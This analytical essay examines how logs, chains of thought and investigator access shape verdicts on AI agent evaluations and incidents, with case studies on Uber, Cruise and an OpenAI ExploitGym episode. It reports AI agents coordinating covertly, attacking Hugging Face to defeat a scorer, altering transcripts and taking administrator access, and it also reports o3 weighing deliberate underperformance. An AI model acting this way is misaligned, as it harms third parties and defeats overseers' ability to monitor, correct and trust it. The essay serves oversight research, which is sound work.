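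But a planted error may be recognisable from its wording alone. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple program that scored each step by its words, without seeing the other steps. It found the planted error in 95 to 100 per cent of runs from the two systems whose logs included the agent's reasoning. A high score on such runs therefore does not show that a model can trace a cause through a log, even though the answer key is correct.

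### What a thinner log can still show

Many logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it was given to read, so a reader cannot tell whether an agent misread a figure or received the wrong one. When Chen and colleagues removed the inputs and the description of the system from their logs, accuracy in identifying the agent at fault fell from 66 to 54 per cent, and accuracy in identifying the faulty step fell from 30 to 17 per cent.

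In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) distinguished detecting a failed run from locating where the failure began. They generated 216 faulty runs and 96 without faults. In each faulty run, one component selected a valid reference to the wrong record, later components updated that record correctly, and a final check detected the mistake.

Given the full log, five language models located the original error in 34 to 97 per cent of runs. When the logs kept mainly the sequence and status of events, the models still recognised nearly every failure, but none located the original error in more than 0.5 per cent of runs. A company that keeps only such logs could count its failures accurately but be unable to explain them.

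Zhu and Pu also made pairs of logs that looked identical although the errors had begun in different places, so the only defensible answer was that the origin could not be determined from the log. Instructions to check whether the evidence was sufficient reduced unsupported answers by 12.5 to 48.6 percentage points in three of the five models. The other two named a single origin every time.

### Summarised and withheld chains of thought

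A log may include every action but omit the model's chain of thought, because a developer can give evaluators the raw text, a summary, or none of it. In Xu and Gao's tests on one system, three AI judges found the planted error in 56 to 59 per cent of runs when they had the reasoning text and in 11 to 15 per cent when they didn't. The drop could be smaller for natural failures, since the planted errors were easiest to recognise in the reasoning text.

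The chain of thought matters most for safety when a model's actions look harmless. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's model o3 considered underperforming on purpose and then answered honestly. Its final answer was the same as one from a model that had never considered underperforming, so an evaluator without the chain of thought would not know there was anything to investigate.

A summary can omit a passage that reveals an intention to cheat, so finding no such passage in a summary is weaker evidence of honesty than finding none in the raw chain of thought. Suppose an evaluator thinks a run is 10 per cent likely to involve deliberate cheating. Suppose also that the raw chain of thought would reveal the intention in 80 per cent of cheating runs and never suggest it in honest ones, and that a summary would preserve the revealing passage half the time. If the evaluator reads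 the raw text and finds nothing, the probability of cheating falls to about 2 per cent. If the evaluator reads only the summary and finds nothing, it falls to about 6 per cent. Without either record, it stays at 10 per cent.

The evaluator also cannot quote the exact words, check their place in the sequence, or see whether the summariser softened them. If the developer wrote the summary or chose the model that did, the company under evaluation has influenced which evidence the evaluator sees.

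METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought that the public did not have. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information. It also says the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. After METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato listed what it had removed from the public version, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. He said the redactions did not affect the conclusions, but outside readers cannot check this.

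Even the raw text is an imperfect guide to a model's reasons. METR (2025) tested whether models revealed that they had used clues to the answer. When a model needed to reason in writing to use a clue, its chain of thought almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that use. This is encouraging for detecting complicated plans, which are hard to carry out without writing anything down. But a model can use a simple clue without mentioning it, and its written reasoning may then be a plausible account that omits the real reason.

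Training can also make the text less informative. If a developer penalises a model for writing about cheating, the model may learn to cheat without writing about it, so an evaluator with the complete log would still need to know how the developer trained the model. METR therefore considered it a good sign that OpenAI had not trained GPT-5.6 Sol against its chain of thought, and was somewhat reassured that the model's misbehaviour was so visible. If a future model seemed much better behaved, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. METR says an ordinary evaluation before release cannot settle whether it had, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

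### Objections to log analysis

Kirgis and colleagues argue that nobody can foresee every shortcut, especially as tasks become longer and agents more capable. They are answering the objection that evaluators should simply build better benchmarks, since a score would measure what it appears to measure if the tasks and grading were sound.

The objection is quite strong for τ-Bench Airline, because an answer key that contradicts the written policy is an ordinary mistake that a careful check before release could have caught. The reply is more convincing for GPT-5.6 Sol, because few designers would have expected a model to use its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests. Designers can close that loophole now only because somebody looked at what the model had done.

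Kirgis and colleagues argue that a success matters less if a small change in the setting would turn it into a failure, because a benchmark is meant to predict how the agent will behave elsewhere. This is their answer to the possible objection that outcomes are what matter, so an agent that succeeds by an unexpected route has still succeeded. The copied bug fixes support them, since copying works only when the fix already exists.

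But some of their safety examples show that a benchmark recorded too few outcomes, which is a different problem. If an agent refunds a customer more than double the correct amount, a better grader could detect that outcome without anyone reading the log. Evaluators need the log when a safe run and a dangerous one end in the same way, as they did with o3.

The hardest objection to answer seems to be that large-scale log analysis depends on AI judges, which also make mistakes and need checking. It can also be expensive, because a single log may contain millions of words. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specified behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the task, and that a judge reads each log only a few times. They also recommend comparing the judge's verdicts with human verdicts on cases not used to write the rubric.

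Their reply is reasonable if people check what the judge flags, as they did for τ-Bench. It is weaker if evaluators report the judge's verdicts directly, because false alarms can far outnumber real cases of a rare behaviour, as they can with preventable deaths. If ten of 1,000 logs contained a dangerous action, a judge with Claude Sonnet 4.5's error rates on τ-Bench would flag nearly all ten, along with about 356 harmless logs. A team could then read only the flagged logs, about a third of the total, and probably find almost every dangerous one. But if the team simply reported the judge's count, it would put the rate of dangerous runs at 37 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

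## Incidents with automated systems before and after the full logs

After an accident, the company that ran the system usually owns the logs, and the people who give the first verdicts have seen little of them. Evaluators who doubt a benchmark score, by contrast, can usually go back to the logs. Three incidents are documented well enough to show how the verdict changed as more of the record came out: a death in Arizona in 2018, a collision in San Francisco in 2023, and an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

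### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An employee in the driver's seat was supposed to take over if needed.

The next day, the city's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the San Francisco Chronicle that the collision would have been difficult to avoid whether a computer or a person was driving, because Herzberg had come "from the shadows right into the roadway". Moir had video from the car's cameras and the operator's account that it was "like a flash". *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault* (Jenkins, 2018) reported her remarks. The Phoenix New Times later pointed out that her department's investigation had only just begun when she spoke.

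Police released a short clip two days after Moir's interview. CBS News reported that the car's lights did not reach Herzberg until a second or two before the impact, which seemed to support Moir. But the clip showed the operator looking down. Fortune (2018) also noted that Herzberg appeared to be in the middle of the road already, which did not fit the idea that she had darted out.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, took 20 months to reach its verdict. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) draws on the car's sensor data, which showed that the driving system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact:

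| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stay still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or stay still, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stay still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
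| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stay still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

The system never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time her classification changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road.

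Uber's automated driving system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking so that false alarms would not cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision. It could not, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

KQED reported from the board's preliminary findings that the car "spotted the woman" about six seconds before hitting her. The timing was roughly right, but a reader might have supposed that the system had recognised a person. The full data show that it had detected something but misclassified it.

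### A video darker than the road

The sensor data concern the car's computer, but Moir had also said that a human driver would have struggled to avoid the collision. To test that claim, the investigators needed to know how well a driver could see.

Herzberg first appears in the video about two seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 130 feet away. At 44 mph, a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would travel almost 100 feet before braking. The car would then need about 70 feet more to stop, based on the braking power Tempe police calculated for it on that road. If a driver could see no more than the video shows, Moir's conclusion was reasonable.

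NTSB investigators who visited the road at the same time of night found it considerably brighter than the recording suggests. Nothing blocked the operator's view 5.6 seconds before the impact, when Herzberg was 350 feet away, about twice the distance needed to stop. In a test under the same lighting, a police officer in the car could see a similarly dressed colleague from 637 feet. That officer was driving at 5 mph and knew whom to look for, so an ordinary driver would have noticed Herzberg at a shorter distance, but the margin is large.

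The operator told investigators that she had been attending to the car's control tablet. The tablet's data showed no interaction in the 19 minutes before the crash, and records from a streaming service showed that her account had been playing a television programme throughout the trip. A camera inside the car recorded her looking down from six seconds to one second before the impact.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor safety practices, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Moir had identified one of these factors, but she was wrong that the collision was hard to avoid. The NTSB did not decide whether Uber was at fault, because by regulation it investigates causes and does not assign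 fault.

The car's manufacturer, Volvo, also simulated what would have happened if Uber had left the car's factory-fitted emergency braking on. Across 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, the car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in a good result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the simulation probably overstates how well its system would have worked. It still suggests that Uber's decision mattered, which no video of the crash could have shown.

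Most of this evidence came from Uber, whose conduct the NTSB was investigating. INSAG had similarly depended on Soviet data after Chernobyl. However, the NTSB could check Uber's figures for the car's movements against separate recorders that Volvo had installed, and the two sets of data matched.

### The Cruise robotaxi

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

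The other driver caused the first collision, but the dragging was a separate event with its own cause. Cruise's first public statements described that collision and the robotaxi's braking, and journalists saw footage that ended before the dragging. On that record, the other driver seemed responsible for everything.

Regulators and Cruise disagreed about what the company had shown officials on 3 October. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the video it saw ended when the robotaxi first stopped, and that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging that followed. The department learned of the dragging from another agency and then asked Cruise for the footage. Cruise said it had played the full video. On 24 October the department suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because it judged that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

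Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise had hired, reported in January 2024 that Cruise staff had tried to play the whole video, but that a poor internet connection had probably prevented some officials from seeing it clearly or in full. Staff knew about the dragging and had decided to rely on the video to show it. The firm blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had intended to deceive anyone.

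If that is right, Cruise's claim that it played the full video and the department's claim that it did not see the dragging could both be true. If anyone in the meeting had mentioned the dragging, the department would have known about it.

The full video could show that the robotaxi had dragged the woman, but not why. An engineering firm, Exponent, used the robotaxi's data to explain the dragging. The system had misclassified the impact as a side collision, so it tried to move out of the road as it would after a minor collision.

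Cruise later agreed to pay $112,500 to California's Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator, which had received crash reports that left out the dragging. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and accepted a $500,000 fine. The admission goes further than the law firm's conclusion, but it does not contradict the firm's findings about the meeting. Although a bad connection might explain why officials missed part of a video, it does not explain why a written report left out the most serious part of the accident.

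### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two AI models on ExploitGym. In this benchmark, an agent receives a program with a known security weakness and must exploit it to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to keep each one isolated. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the 700 ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

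In their first accounts, the companies explained the break-in as a search for the test's answers. This was plausible because people who test AI agents keep some of their data on Hugging Face.

In August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded instead, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents' main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

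Their best argument for this is the order of events. Within hours of setting up the message board on 8 July, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags, so they already had the answers when the attack began on 11 July. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in an unintended way. They hoped to learn from records on Hugging Face how to get past this check.

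OpenAI had never set up such a check. The agents could have scored full marks by submitting the flags they had, so a mistaken belief about the scorer appears to have caused much of the attack.

The investigators also had an AI model look for motives in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
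|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Reset the program under test | 25 |
| Carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

These counts alone do not rule out the first explanation, because almost as many agents were looking for solutions or transcripts as for the scorer. When the model had to choose one main motive for each agent, it classified about 60 per cent as trying to understand or reach the scorer and about 30 per cent as wanting solutions or transcripts. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications closely and warn that the two motives are hard to separate, since an agent might want another agent's transcript to study how the scorer had treated it.

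The evidence for the agents' motives also comes from their chains of thought, which can omit the real reason for an action. But here the chains of thought are fairly convincing, because the agents spent days on projects to fool the scorer, which made sense only if they expected the check.

### How the evidence grew over three visits

The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. At first they did not know how much of the incident they were seeing.

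| Visit | Transcripts available | How OpenAI had selected them | Activity covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Signs of steps in the intrusion | Unknown |
| 5 to 6 August | About 285 | The same | About 30% of messages about the attack |
| 15 to 16 August | About 1,300 | Any use of the main message board, plus the earlier set | Just over 90% of all activity on the board |

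The investigators began with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI provided another 200 or so transcripts and the board's full 1.2 million entries, which arrived late on the last day. Most of these entries were fragments of files, and the reassembled data came to more than 70,000 messages and files. In their first draft, the investigators said they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how OpenAI had put the data together.

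On 3 August they sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data, but said they would continue with the data they had if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to continue because it expected the broader set to take much longer to assemble.

During the second visit, they learned that OpenAI had found the 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. That is a sensible way to find out how an attack worked, but it would miss most agents that used the message board and stayed out of the attack. The transcripts therefore could not show what proportion of agents had joined.

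The investigators then tested how complete the set was. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, of which 15 concerned the attack, then looked for the agents that had written those 15 and found three. A closer search by OpenAI found six. Fifteen messages are too few for a precise estimate, but OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 and put the share found at roughly 30 per cent. If the investigators had published at this point, their account of the attack would have left out most of the agents' activity.

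The investigators' second draft stated this limitation, and OpenAI invited them back to address it. This time OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym run from the main period whose transcript mentioned the message board, and found 1,196. The investigators drew another 100 messages and identified the agent behind 99 of them.

### What the broader set changed

After the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. Once they had almost every agent's transcript, they could count how many agents had joined the attack. They could trace a message to the agent that wrote it and those that read it, and so reconstruct how the agents' projects had developed.

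The investigators had also misread the word "PHASEONE", which appeared often on the message board and in the agents' reasoning. They had taken it for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects, but learned during the last visit that it was an agent's name. The agent that started the board had named itself after its task, which involved a program with "PhaseOne" in its name. A later agent with the same task and a much larger budget took a similar name and became its successor. "PHASEONE" usually meant this later agent.

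The mistake was understandable, but it affected the account of what caused the incident. A "phase one" suggests that the agents were following a shared plan, but the messages referred to a single agent that assigned much of the work, including about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The investigators had received the full board during their first visit, but not the transcripts that showed who had written the messages.

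On the last visit, the investigators also found that agents had altered parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, and the true share is probably somewhat higher. They had missed this in their earlier search for deception. All the alterations they found were small and easy to recognise, but they acknowledge that they might have missed subtler ones. As with the police statements after Hillsborough, a reader who did not know to look for changes would have taken these transcripts for the originals.

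The broader set left one important event unexplained. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the attack's main coordinators. Hugging Face did not lock out the remaining agents until the 13th, by which time the attack had already faded. The investigators suspect that something outside the agents shut them down, but they do not know what.

### What the investigators could not examine

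OpenAI set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The investigators did not examine the unauthorised message boards that agents had used in training since May, or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. They also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response to the attack.

The most serious omission for judging cause is how the agents came to behave this way. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted one another's assignments so readily. The investigators could not pursue this because training was outside the scope of their investigation.

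OpenAI added a question about whether the benchmark, ExploitGym, had contributed to the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues think it did. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its programs cannot be broken into through the intended weakness, and an agent with an impossible task has more reason to look for a way to cheat.

This is plausible, but nobody tested it by giving the same agents only solvable tasks. The investigators could not run the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The agreed questions also covered the benchmark's role in the attack but not the role of training, a limit that tends to lead investigators to find causes in the test rather than in the model.

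Some activity was also missing from the data. Agents exchanged some messages elsewhere, but the investigators believe these were a small minority of the traffic. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the run. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it, so the agents might have edited or deleted messages before the copy was made. The investigators saw some failed attempts to do this and think a material change is unlikely.

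### Unreliable AI readers

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If they averaged two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 60 working years to read 1,300 of them.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote over a thousand pages of analysis. They checked what they could, but they often had to trust it, and they caught some of its mistakes only after a while. In one case it had left out a large amount of data from a draft chart. In another it reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

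The AI reader also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description. The AI reader did not clearly say that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reader to check, it suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had carried out the attack, accounting for about 5 per cent of the agents involved. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but are not confident they would have detected any.

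A person can check a passage in which an AI reader quotes an agent discussing the scorer, but checking a report that something never happened would mean reading everything. For example, the investigators found no agent that had tried to alert a human, and only three to six that had considered it. This is probably right about what was typical, but a few exceptions could easily have gone unnoticed.

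### Doubts about independence

The investigation's independence could fairly be questioned. OpenAI limited its scope, supplied all the data and could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim quotations in the public one. OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the investigators changed the emphasis and tone of some passages in response. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free.

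METR also depends on good relations with AI companies, and a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. The investigators say this influenced some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction.

They reply that they took no payment and stand by their conclusions on the agreed questions. They say OpenAI's staff were forthcoming and provided over a thousand unredacted transcripts. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted.

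The reply answers the charge that the report is false better than the charge that it is too gentle. Every statement in a report can be true while its emphasis favours the company, and outsiders cannot judge the emphasis without the evidence. But OpenAI provided the broader set of evidence after the investigators had said in writing that the earlier set was incomplete, and some of what they then found was unwelcome. Stating the gap seems to have helped them close it, although another company might have published the weaker report instead.

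### Access for future investigations

METR published its own outline of such an investigation on 28 July, the day before it reached an agreement with OpenAI. The agreement did not cover three subjects in that outline: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. These subjects, together with what the investigators asked for during their visits, indicate what access a future team would need.

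| Access | What this team had | Limit it would remove |
|---|---|---|
| All relevant transcripts, found by a search that investigators can check | Only on the last visit | Unknown selection by the company |
| Direct access to the company's stored data | Could only request datasets | Dependence on the company to find and assemble the evidence |
| Use of the model involved | None | No way to test what caused the behaviour or how much worse it could become |
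| Training records | Out of scope | No explanation of where the behaviour came from |
| Records from before and after the chosen dates | Almost none | No way to tell whether the attack was part of a pattern |
| More time and computing capacity | Six days, with a usage limit that OpenAI raised tenfold | Too little checking of the AI readers' work |
| Freedom to publish supporting passages | OpenAI could redact them | Readers unable to check the conclusions |

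The investigators explicitly requested broader data, an account of how OpenAI had selected it, and higher usage limits. To study the three omitted subjects, a team would need the model, the training records and a wider range of dates. Freedom to publish goes beyond the terms METR accepted here, and companies have some legitimate reasons to resist it, such as protecting trade secrets or the details of an attack. A second outside reviewer with access to the unredacted evidence could partly overcome the restrictions on publishing without making everything public.

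Whatever access investigators have, they cannot recover activity that nobody recorded or reliably restore a record that an agent has altered. To make altered records recoverable, companies would have to copy the logs during each run to a place the agents cannot reach.
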